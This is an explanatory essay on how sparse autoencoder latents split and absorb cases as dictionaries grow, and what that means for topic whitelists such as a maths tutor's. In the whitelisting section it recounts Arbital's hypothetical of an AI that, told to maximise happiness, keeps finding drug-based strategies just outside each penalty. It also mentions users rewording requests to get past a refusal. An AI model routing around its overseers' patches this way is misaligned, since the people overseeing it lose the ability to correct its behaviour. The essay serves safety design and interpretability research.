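# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and what it means for whitelists built on learned features

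## Whitelists, permitted categories and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a model trained on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part is called a latent, and the latents together form a dictionary. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as rugby or Albert Einstein. A designer who wants to specify which subjects an AI system may work on might therefore be tempted to use the latent for each subject instead of defining the subject in words.

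Feature splitting complicates this plan. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, and some latents that still look general stop firing on cases they seem to cover. The latents a designer finds therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary. How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the latents, which here is as entries in a whitelist.

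### Whitelists and blacklists

Suppose a designer wants a tutoring system for school pupils to act only on passages of mathematics. A blacklist would name what the tutor must not touch, such as history essays, medical questions and gossip, and permit everything else. A whitelist would have a single entry, mathematics, and the tutor would refuse everything else. The two lists differ in how they handle requests nobody foresaw. If a pupil pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks whether to sign it, a tutor with the blacklist will give advice until somebody adds contracts to the list, while a tutor with the whitelist will refuse from the first day.

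Blacklists have a further weakness when the system itself searches for ways to reach a goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives an example in which programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. As the AI grows more capable, it finds that it could administer heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it plans research into a new drug that isn't listed. After further patches, it plans to pay people to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. In general, people add a penalty to exclude an optimum they dislike, and once the system's options widen again, it settles on a new optimum close to the old one that differs just enough to escape the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*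 explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the system's objective, so something very similar probably will too.

Arbital lists the argument's preconditions. The system must be searching for whatever serves its goal. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option close to a banned one, which is true of chemistry but not of noughts and crosses. And nobody can have an exact definition of success, such as checkmate in chess. A commenter under the article accepted the reasoning but argued that sensible people will not build a system to "maximise this, except by these bad methods", because any such design looks doomed from the start. That is a fair objection for agents, and a tutor built on a language model may not maximise anything in the relevant sense. But a pupil who asks the tutor to write an essay and is refused will search for the nearest wording that gets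 through.

Arbital prefers AIs that work inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies". In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, developed a version of the idea for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The title refers to a standard example in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. Turner's agent assigns probabilities to what each object around it might be. When its actions shift those probabilities, it incurs a penalty in proportion to the probability that moved, unless its training examples showed that kind of change as acceptable. Turner tested the agent in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated sensor noise. At reasonable noise levels, it finished every world without a side effect, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80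 vases.

These were toy worlds, but TurnTrout also claimed in the post that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour. That is true when an entry is missing, but not when an entry is too broad. If the tutor's entry for mathematics covers any passage that contains numbers, the tutor will read the tenancy agreement after all, because the agreement states the rent. So a whitelist spares the designer from having to foresee every bad case, but the designer has to say where each permitted category ends.

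Turner's post also gives an early warning that what a whitelist permits can change when the agent's units change. The post assumes that the agent can divide the world into discrete objects at one level, without having to pick out a forest, a tree and the tree's bark all at once, and that this division doesn't change. In Turner's counterexample, a whitelist discourages an agent from breaking up a tile floor. If the agent later comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles, removing a tile no longer registers as breaking anything, so the whitelist now permits it even though nobody has edited the list.

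Whitelisting by topic is already a practical concern for deployed language models. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call it scoping, where the model answers queries that fit its purpose, such as questions about a product's documentation, and refuses all others. They tested several techniques on three families of models. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples worked best when they had diverse examples of irrelevant queries. When that diversity was low, the Circuit Breakers technique still performed quite well. The boundary that fine-tuning produces therefore depends on how well somebody has sampled queries outside the category, which a whitelist was supposed to make unnecessary.

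### Conservative boundaries

A designer has to decide how tightly to draw the boundary around the known good cases. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* begins with an example in which someone has a numerical concept in mind and reports that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fall under it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four categories fit all seven answers, but they differ in whether they include numbers that nobody asked about, such as 7, 9 and 21.

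| Category | Character | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Simple | In | In | In |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Simple and conservative | In | In | Out |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Slightly less simple, more conservative | In | Out | Out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Conservative, not simple | Out | Out | Out |

A conservative concept boundary is a simple rule that fits the examples and counts as few things as possible as positive. Given examples such as 3 and 19, a learner that selects only for simplicity arrives at "all odd numbers" and accepts −1 and 9^999, which resemble the examples only in being odd. If it selects only for narrowness, it memorises the list and can never accept anything new.

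Arbital's burrito problem has the same structure, but the stakes are higher. An AI sees five burritos and five things that are not burritos, then must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison unless the negative examples include a poisoned burrito. If the designers add one containing botulinum toxin, the AI may learn to avoid botulinum and still allow ricin. If they add ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. The hope behind conservatism is that the positive examples can solve this problem. All five burritos are free of every poison, including the ones nobody thought of, so a boundary drawn closely around them should exclude poison. A rule that allows "only these five exact molecular configurations" would also be safe, but it is not simple and would exclude any new burrito the AI could realistically make.

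*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) makes the same point with screwdrivers. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should produce a fairly average screwdriver. If it uses the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it may produce an extremely tiny one, which is cheap to make and still fits the concept. If it uses a perfectly minimal concept, it may report that it cannot make screwdrivers, because it cannot duplicate any of the 10,000 to the precision at which they were scanned.

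One suggestion from Taylor and colleagues is to define the conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. They borrow the notion of ambiguity from KWIK learning ("knows what it knows"), in which a learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, gives a verdict only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a human. In the number example, a learner that considers all four categories rejects 6 and asks about 7, 9 and 21. It accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19 without asking, because the memorised list contains no other numbers. If the designer rules out the list as implausible, the learner also accepts 7, 11 and 17. The method accepts nothing outside the narrowest hypothesis without asking, so the designer still sets the boundary by choosing which hypotheses to include. Taylor and colleagues also note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes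 of hypothesis, and that the useful guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. They were unsure whether concepts that seem suitably cautious, but are neither as small nor as simple as possible, form a natural kind.

A reader of the Arbital article asked whether the idea amounts to a simple classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives. This problem is different because the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The data then lacks the information needed to tell what the designers meant, and the only protection left is to stay close to the positive examples. According to the article, that protection is limited, because even a simple and conservative category may contain a dangerous instance, which enough optimisation pressure will tend to find.

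### Why a designer might point at a latent

The most direct way to write a whitelist entry is in words, but an automated system then needs another model to interpret them. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a prompt that casts a language model as this kind of gatekeeper. Someone pastes in a short description of a domain's scope, tasks and exclusions, and the model sorts each question into one of three classes: inside the domain, outside it but related, or unrelated. A question counts as related if it is topically adjacent or has a "meaningful bridge" to the domain. The gatekeeper model decides what makes a bridge meaningful, and the designer cannot look up the rule it applies.

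A verbal definition also compresses a great deal. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is one word to a human, but the region of possible molecules it covers has a very complicated shape. "Mathematics" similarly includes a proof written without symbols and a word problem about two trains, but not a football league table or a knitting pattern, though both are full of numbers. A language model has learned much of this shape from its training text. If the model represents the property internally, a designer who can locate that representation gets the complicated boundary without having to describe it.

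A commenter on Arbital separated two situations that the burrito problem runs together. In one, the designers hope that the AI will generalise the word "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and the commenter felt hopeless about that. In the other, "burrito" means whatever some burrito-identifier would accept, and the identifier is a process that people can run. A latent with a threshold is such a process, so the designers can apply it to a million passages before deployment and read the ones it accepts. Whether it accepts the right ones is still an open question, but the designers can now answer it by measurement.

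*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to establish sparse autoencoders for language models, lists monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the things a good decomposition would allow. Before that, TurnTrout had regarded a whitelist of object classes as a rough approximation to a better whitelist, defined in a learned latent space, where the penalty for a change is its distance from the nearest permitted change, but allowed that such a space might turn out "insufficiently granular". (A latent space here is the whole compressed space that a model learns, while a latent in a sparse autoencoder is a single unit.) Taylor and colleagues considered a related proposal, in which an autoencoder finds the important features of the training examples and the system generates new cases that resemble them in those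 features. They worried that the autoencoder might wrongly treat some odd inputs as a match.

The tutor is an easy case in one respect. Arbital insists that a conservative boundary should enclose the causes of what a system perceives, since a wholesome burrito and a poisoned one can produce the same photograph. The tutor's designer wants to permit or refuse the passage of text itself, so there is no hidden cause to consider. If latents cannot provide a usable boundary for the tutor, they are unlikely to provide one for burritos.

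### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are poor signals for a category such as mathematics. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a whitelist entry that pointed to it would permit all four. They attribute this mixing to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property a direction, which is its own combination of many neurons. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

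It operates on one activation vector at a time. Call the vector x: the n numbers that the network holds at a chosen point in its processing for one token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder turns x into m latent values:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a vector of learned offsets, and σ a function that sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. Latent i is active on x when f_i(x) is greater than zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latent values:

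x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is d_i, the direction of latent i. The decoder outputs f_1(x)d_1 + f_2(x)d_2 + … + f_m(x)d_m plus a constant. Most of the terms are zero, so the autoencoder represents x as a short list of directions, each with a strength.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible over a large body of text:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. S is a penalty that grows as the description becomes less sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Activating another latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

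In the original design, S is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent values. Suppose, as an idealised case, that d_i has length one and is perpendicular to the other active directions, and that x has a component of size c along it. The best value a for the latent minimises (c − a)² + λa, which gives a = c − λ/2 when c is above λ/2 and zero otherwise. Every active latent is therefore λ/2 too low, and a property that is only faintly present is recorded as absent. Leask and colleagues report the first effect, the suppression of latent values, as a known defect of the L1 penalty and a motive for the newer designs. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values for each input. BatchTopK autoencoders apply that limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate cut-off for each latent and set anything below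 it to zero. The choice of design matters for a whitelist because each one applies a different rule for when a weak sign of mathematics counts as none.

Dictionary size (m, the number of latents) and L0 (the average number of latents active on one input) describe most of what a designer chooses. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents and an identical sparsity penalty. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, but L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9. On a typical input, almost 5 per cent of the latents are active in the smallest dictionary, and fewer than one in two thousand are active in the largest. The average latent is therefore active on a smaller share of inputs as the dictionary grows. Dictionary size and sparsity determine the dictionary's resolution,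 meaning how finely it divides what the network represents.

Training rewards a latent for helping to reconstruct activation vectors with few active latents. The loss has no term for matching human categories such as mathematics. Latents often match such categories, which is welcome, but the match is a by-product.

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whereas a latent is a unit of the autoencoder's dictionary. A latent depends on the network, the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training text, and it may or may not correspond to a feature. The literature often uses "feature" for both, as Bricken and colleagues do. They leave open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they lean towards features having some independent existence because they found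 similar ones in different models.

### Entries, errors and matches

An entry consists of a list K of latents and a threshold t_i for each one. It permits an input x when at least one latent on the list exceeds its threshold, that is, when f_i(x) > t_i for some i in K. Since an autoencoder processes one token at a time and the tutor has to decide about whole passages, let the value of a latent on a passage be its highest value on any token. The drawback is that one equation in a long biography of Newton may be enough to admit the biography.

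The designer has few ways to adjust such an entry, such as lengthening the list, which can only permit more, or raising the threshold, which can only permit less. A threshold also treats the strength of a latent's activation as confidence that the input belongs to the category, though the two can differ. In a discussion on Arbital, one contributor proposed that an AI unsure what "burrito" means should make the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing. A latent's value is closer to a measure of how burrito-like something is. A page dense with symbols may activate a mathematics latent strongly while a word problem about trains barely activates it, although the designer has no doubt that both are mathematics.

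The permitted category is the set of cases that the designer intends to allow, but the entry may allow a different set. A false permission is a case outside the category that the entry allows, such as the tenancy agreement in the tutor example. A false refusal is a case inside the category that the entry refuses, such as the trains. These are a classifier's false positives and false negatives, and the usual summary measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases the entry allows that belong to the category, and false permissions lower it. Recall is the share of the category's cases that the entry allows, and false refusals lower it.

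The following criterion is this reference's own and not a standard of the field. An entry matches a permitted category, on a stated set of inputs, when

- false permissions make up no more than a stated share of the cases it permits (precision is at least one minus that share);
- false refusals make up no more than a stated share of the cases in the category (recall is at least one minus that share);
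- the list of latents is short enough that it does not merely enumerate known cases.

The statement has to specify the set of inputs because precision depends on it. Suppose that the tutor receives 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 are mathematics, and that its entry permits 950 of those along with 90 of the other 9,000. Recall is 95 per cent and precision is about 91 per cent. If only 100 of the 10,000 passages were mathematics, the same entry with the same error rates would permit 95 of them and 99 others. Precision would drop to 49 per cent, even though the latents had not changed. If the designer had required that at most 10 per cent of permitted passages be non-mathematical, the entry would count as a match in the first setting but clearly fail in the second.

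The designer decides how strict each limit should be, and the reasoning behind conservative concepts suggests making the limits unequal. One commenter on Arbital sketched a loss for conservative classifiers that weights the false positive rate a hundred times as heavily as the false negative rate, with a further term to keep the classifier simple. That ratio is probably excessive for a tutor, where a false permission usually means some time wasted on a tenancy agreement, but it might be too low for a system that handles medicines. Both systems still need a limit on false refusals, since an entry could otherwise avoid all false permissions by permitting nothing. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an overview of the wiki's articles on the subject, uses the heading "Safe but useless" for systems of that kind.

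The limit on the length of the list serves the same purpose as simplicity in the number example. With 98,304 latents and a few hundred sample passages, a designer could probably find, for nearly every passage, a narrow latent that fires on it and on none of the counterexamples. The resulting entry would score almost perfectly on those samples, but it would be the equivalent of "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". There is no exact length at which a list becomes an enumeration, but three hundred latents for three hundred passages clearly are one, and ten latents that cover thousands of passages clearly are not. Testing on passages not used to choose the latents also catches much of the problem, because a memorised list does badly on new cases.

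Those test passages should include hard ones. The three classes of the gatekeeper prompt in *OffTopicEval* are useful here, because almost any entry would look good on a test set made up of mathematics and wholly unrelated text. The tutor's hard cases are in the related class: a physics derivation, a page of accounts, a program that lists prime numbers, a biography of Newton. The designer has to decide which of these to permit before measuring anything. Here, the permitted category is passages that state, work through or explain a mathematical problem or result, in any notation. The derivation then counts as mathematics for as long as it is solving equations, and the accounts and the biography are excluded. Two sensible designers could label the program differently.

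## How one latent becomes several as the dictionary grows

With the test passages labelled, the tutor's designer can look for a latent to put in the entry for mathematics. The number of candidates depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this in 2023 and called it feature splitting. They studied a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 512 neurons. It was tiny even for its time, but they could train many dictionaries on the same activations and compare them latent by latent. Their main comparisons use dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

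### Base64 text

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent seems to respond to every token of such strings, while in the dictionary with 4,096, three latents cover these tokens between them. Bricken and colleagues had already studied one of the three in detail as a base64 latent and were puzzled that it did not activate on some base64 strings.

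Two of the latents were easy to tell apart because one responds more to letters and the other to digits. The researchers think this split comes from tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens. Neighbouring digits end up in the same token, so after a token made of digits, the network can predict that the next one will not start with a digit.

The remaining latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This led the researchers to decode the passages that activated each of the three latents most strongly and look for readable characters. They found stretches of ASCII, the standard code for typed text, in the passages for this latent and none in those for the other two. The network apparently distinguishes base64 that encodes readable text from base64 that does not.

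Together, the three latents seem to cover what the single latent covered before, and the dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues were pleased that the method had found a distinction nobody was looking for, but that distinction is a problem for a designer who wants to permit base64 text. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, the latent that responds more to letters looks like a good base64 latent on its strongest examples, yet a whitelist entry containing only that latent would block some base64 text. To complete the entry, the designer would have to find a latent for encoded ASCII without knowing beforehand that it existed.

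Latents for single tokens also split. In small dictionaries, some latents fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries replace the "P" latent with many that fire on "P" in different contexts. Other latents fire on any token in a particular context, then narrow to particular tokens in that context as the dictionary grows.

### Mathematics and physics

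The dictionary with 512 latents has three that respond to tokens in different kinds of technical writing. One of them fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, and also on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase is about to follow. The largest of the three dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, has narrower ones for machine-learning prose, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory. The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a". These latents respond to small words in certain kinds of prose rather than to whole passages of mathematics, so the tutor's whitelist entry would work only because a passage counts as active if any one of its tokens does.

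To trace which latents came from which, Bricken and colleagues used a measure called masked cosine similarity. For latents a and b, take only the tokens on which a is active and compute

Σ f_a f_b / (√Σ f_a² · √Σ f_b²)

They then repeated the calculation on the tokens where b is active and kept the larger result. They linked two latents when this number exceeded about 0.4, a cut-off they chose because it gave a graph small enough to draw but rich enough to be interesting.

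Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary size both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the graph connecting them was not a tree. A narrow latent can therefore have two broad predecessors, only one of which the designer had permitted. This means that a designer who moves to a larger dictionary cannot safely replace each latent on the whitelist with all its descendants. Leask and colleagues suggest that latents merge because a latent for a narrow combination of concepts can make the description sparser.

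Some of the links may be spurious, however. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines a criterion from earlier work, which treats one latent as the parent of another if it is active on a large enough share of the tokens where the other is active. When Cao and colleagues applied it to their own autoencoders, it paired some latents with unrelated meanings. One apparent parent fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", while one of its apparent children fires on political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is active whenever the political one is, but only faintly. Cao and colleagues also describe a latent that fires on about a fifth of all tokens, with no meaning they could discern. Because it is active so often, it counts as a parent of almost any other latent.

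Masked cosine similarity has the same weakness because it ignores scale. If one latent is 0.1 on every token where another is 5, their similarity on those tokens is 1. Cao and colleagues' examples come from newer autoencoders, so they don't refute the 2023 graph, but they are a reason to read what both latents respond to before treating a link between them as evidence of splitting. The base64 case is better supported because the researchers read the examples its latents responded to.

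### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

Features in a one-layer network might split in ways that features in larger models do not. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for San Francisco, which became two in the 4,194,304-latent dictionary and eleven in the largest.

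The sizes overstate how much finer the larger dictionaries were, because many latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 per cent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million working latents. The largest dictionary therefore had about eleven times as many working latents as the smallest, although it was thirty-two times the size. The number of San Francisco latents grew by the same factor, but one city is too little evidence for a general rule. A designer who compares dictionaries should at least count the live latents.

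Larger dictionaries also contain latents that did not split off from anything. Near the San Francisco latents, for example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. For the kinds of concept the researchers checked, such as cities and chemical elements, the chance reached one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If branches of mathematics behave the same way, algebra will get its own latent at a much smaller dictionary size than knot theory will, and a whitelist entry built from the latents for separate branches will be weakest on the rare ones.

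### Why spare latents become narrow ones

Splitting occurs because training favors reconstructions that are sparse. Suppose the network represents "mathematics" and "algebra" as two perpendicular directions, and an algebra passage has a component of 3 along the first and 4 along the second. A dictionary with one latent for each direction activates both, for an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. If the dictionary has an additional latent available, that latent can point along the combined direction instead. The combined vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so this latent alone can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of 5. The combined latent also helps a TopK autoencoder, which then uses one of its k active latents instead of two.

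*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for both designs. It attributes the result to the sparsity term, which scores each input separately and so does not reward using the same latent for the same concept across passages. The saving in the example is exact only if algebra passages always mix the two directions in a 3-to-4 ratio. When the ratio varies, the single latent reconstructs some passages poorly, and training has to balance that error against the saving or use more latents for other ratios.

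In principle, splitting can continue for a long time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) restates an older result that once a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty is wide enough, one of the best solutions has a separate latent for every data point. This is the memorised list from the number example, here produced by the sparsity penalty. But much narrower dictionaries can sometimes do equally well. When the data formed a simple cross with four arms, an optimal dictionary needed only four of the 30 available latents.

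The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects how many features a dictionary finds. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a puzzle whose structure limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to sixteen times the number of neurons. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or somewhat more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01 it kept growing at every size tested, and with a coefficient of 10 the features vanished. In a language model nobody knows the true number of features in advance, so a designer cannot tell from the puzzle at what dictionary size the number of mathematics features would level off, or whether that size would be practical to train.

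### Counting splits with sparse probes

To measure how common splits are, researchers need a category with reliable labels. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

Their tool is the k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use only k latents. For each letter, they proceed as follows:

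1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone.
3. Measure the probe's F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).
4. Raise k by one and repeat, up to k = 15. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count a split.

In one dictionary with 16,000 latents, F1 for the letter L jumps when k, the number of latents the probe uses, goes from 1 to 2. One latent fires on words that begin with a lower-case "l" and the other on words that begin with a capital. For the letter N, the second latent adds very little. Chanin and colleagues chose an F1 increase of 0.03 as the threshold for counting a split after looking at cases like these, where a visible split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

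They also found more splits in sparser dictionaries. This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiment, in which the count kept growing when the pressure towards sparsity was weak, but the two experiments measured different things. One measured how many latents are needed to recognise a single letter, and the other how many features a whole dictionary appears to contain. A designer trying to remove splits by adjusting sparsity cannot assume that either increasing or decreasing it is safe.

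The 0.03 rule can miss splitting that matters for whitelists. Suppose the best latent for a category makes no false permissions and covers 60 per cent of the cases. Its F1 is 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75, and a second latent that covers the rest would raise this to 1, which the rule counts as a split. If instead the best latent covers 70 per cent and thirty narrow latents cover 1 per cent each, F1 starts at 0.82 and each further latent adds less than 0.01. The rule then counts no splits even though the best latent misses 30 per cent of the category, so a low split count is reassuring only when recall is also high.

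A probe can also give each latent its own weight, whereas a whitelist entry permits whatever any latent on its list accepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a procedure closer to what a whitelist designer would do. It considers the 20 latents best aligned with a letter and adds up to ten of them to the list, each only if it raises the F1 of the union by more than 0.03. The list can therefore miss cases that only a latent below this threshold would catch.

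Researchers disagree about whether a split is a fault. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, penalizes a dictionary even for interpretable splits, on the view that general concepts should stay whole. Chanin and colleagues are less concerned, because the pieces are easy to identify and separate latents for "L" and "l" may even be more useful than one. For a whitelist, I would accept a split as long as the pieces are few and somebody has checked that none is missing.

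The number of latents that one splits into depends on the autoencoder's design as well as on dictionary size and sparsity. Jin and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents and matched levels of sparsity, and found different degrees of splitting. They also tested the larger Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, but the improvements they claim there concern other defects of the dictionaries, so their work provides little evidence about how often latents split in larger models.

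### The mathematics entry at two sizes

Suppose the tutor ran on Bricken and colleagues' small network. With 512 latents, the designer would have to make the whitelist entry from latents for technical writing. With 16,384, the designer could list only the latent for abstract algebra and topology, or also include the one for gravitation and field theory. The verdicts in the table were not measured; they are what one would expect from the descriptions of these latents.

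| Passage | In the permitted category? | 512 latents: technical writing | 16,384 latents: algebra and topology | 16,384 latents: gravitation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in abstract algebra | Yes | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Derivation that solves equations for gravity | Yes | Permits | Refuses | Permits |
| Essay on theories of gravity, no equations | No | Permits | Refuses | Permits |
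| Article describing a machine-learning dataset | No | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Word problem about two trains | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The verdicts on the derivation, the essay and the machine-learning article all change between the first column and the second, although the designer's idea of mathematics has stayed the same. The larger dictionary lets the designer leave out the article, but it does not help separate the derivation from the essay. The designer wants to distinguish working through a problem from talking about a subject, and the gravitation latent marks the subject. A still larger dictionary might split that latent, but the split could as easily follow the difference between "the" and "a" as the distinction the designer cares about. The problem about trains stays outside the whitelist at either size because it is written in everyday prose.

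Merging creates a problem that the designer can't solve by choosing which latents to whitelist. Suppose a latent in the larger dictionary fires on "the total" and similar phrases, having taken over some cases from a mathematics latent and others from a business-writing latent. If the designer whitelists it, the mathematics tutor will accept a page of accounts, but otherwise the tutor will refuse some sums that the old entry allowed.

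### Splits that a longer list repairs

A split does little harm to a whitelist entry when the narrow latents together permit what the broad one permitted. The designer then lists all the narrow latents, and the main work is finding them. The letter L needs two latents, base64 needs three in a dictionary of 4,096, and San Francisco needs eleven, which is still a short list.

Other splits leave cases that no reasonable whitelist can cover. In one of the Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues examined, a latent appears to stand for "starts with S" and reaches an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent takes over cases from the general one. The designer can add the latent for "short" to the whitelist, but that fixes only one word. If many words are absorbed this way,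 the whitelist needs a
 separate entry for each.

A category can also split into pieces that nobody can name. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from GPT-2 Small in which a two-valued property, concerning position in a sentence-completion task, is spread over at least ten latents. Each fires on a small set of prompts with no discernible theme, and the sets hardly overlap. A whitelist of ten latents would be acceptable, but a designer browsing the dictionary for a latent about position would not recognise any of them and would need labelled examples to find them.

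The tutor's designer can tell which situation applies by running the longer list on the labelled passages and reading the mathematical ones it rejects. If the rejected passages share a topic, such as geometry, the dictionary probably has a latent for it that belongs on the list. If they have nothing in common and the general latent is inactive for no apparent reason, a longer list probably won't fix the problem.

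## Absorption, or why a general latent misses some of its own cases

The latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", even though Gemma-2-2B can name the word's first letter and anyone who had read the latent's other examples would expect it to fire there. The sparsity penalty causes this gap because it rewards such omissions whenever one feature implies another.

### The arithmetic of a missing case

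Suppose the network represents two features as perpendicular directions of length one. The parent, p, is present when a word begins with S. The child, c, is present only when the word is *short*, so it never occurs without the parent. The activation vector is p + c for *short* and p for other S words.

A dictionary with one latent for each direction activates both on "short", each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second latent instead points along p + c, which has length √2, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own with a value of about 1.41. The penalty on "short" then falls by about 0.586. If child cases make up 5 per cent of inputs, the average loss falls by 0.05 × 0.586, or about 0.029, times the sparsity weight λ. A TopK autoencoder also benefits, because the change frees one of its k active latents.

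The saving depends on the parent's latent being off when the word is "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice. A negative weight in the encoder is enough to turn it off. If the latent's encoder direction is p − c, its value is 1 on an ordinary S word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so a designer who inspects that direction, or the words that activate the latent most strongly, will see "begins with S" but not the exception.

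Here the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, whereas in the earlier example of mathematics and algebra it had an extra latent. Merging still lowers the loss.

### Four features with known answers

Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. The features were four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each input was the sum of the directions present in it. The first feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

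When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then made the second feature occur only alongside the first, still in 5 per cent of inputs. The first feature's latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing when the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent now pointed along the sum of the two. The latents for the other two features were as accurate as before. Firing one latent instead of two when both features are present lowers the sparsity penalty, with a coefficient of 0.00003, by an average of roughly a millionth per input. That small reduction was enough to favour the new solution because both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly.

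Features in a real network vary in strength, so the researchers also let the parent's strength vary a little. The merged latent fixes the ratio of parent to child, and the autoencoder corrects for this by activating the parent's latent weakly. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They give these sample values:

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
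|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

Partial absorption can be as bad as full absorption for a whitelist entry with a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the parent's latent would accept the first row and reject the other three, even though the parent feature is equally strong in the first two rows.

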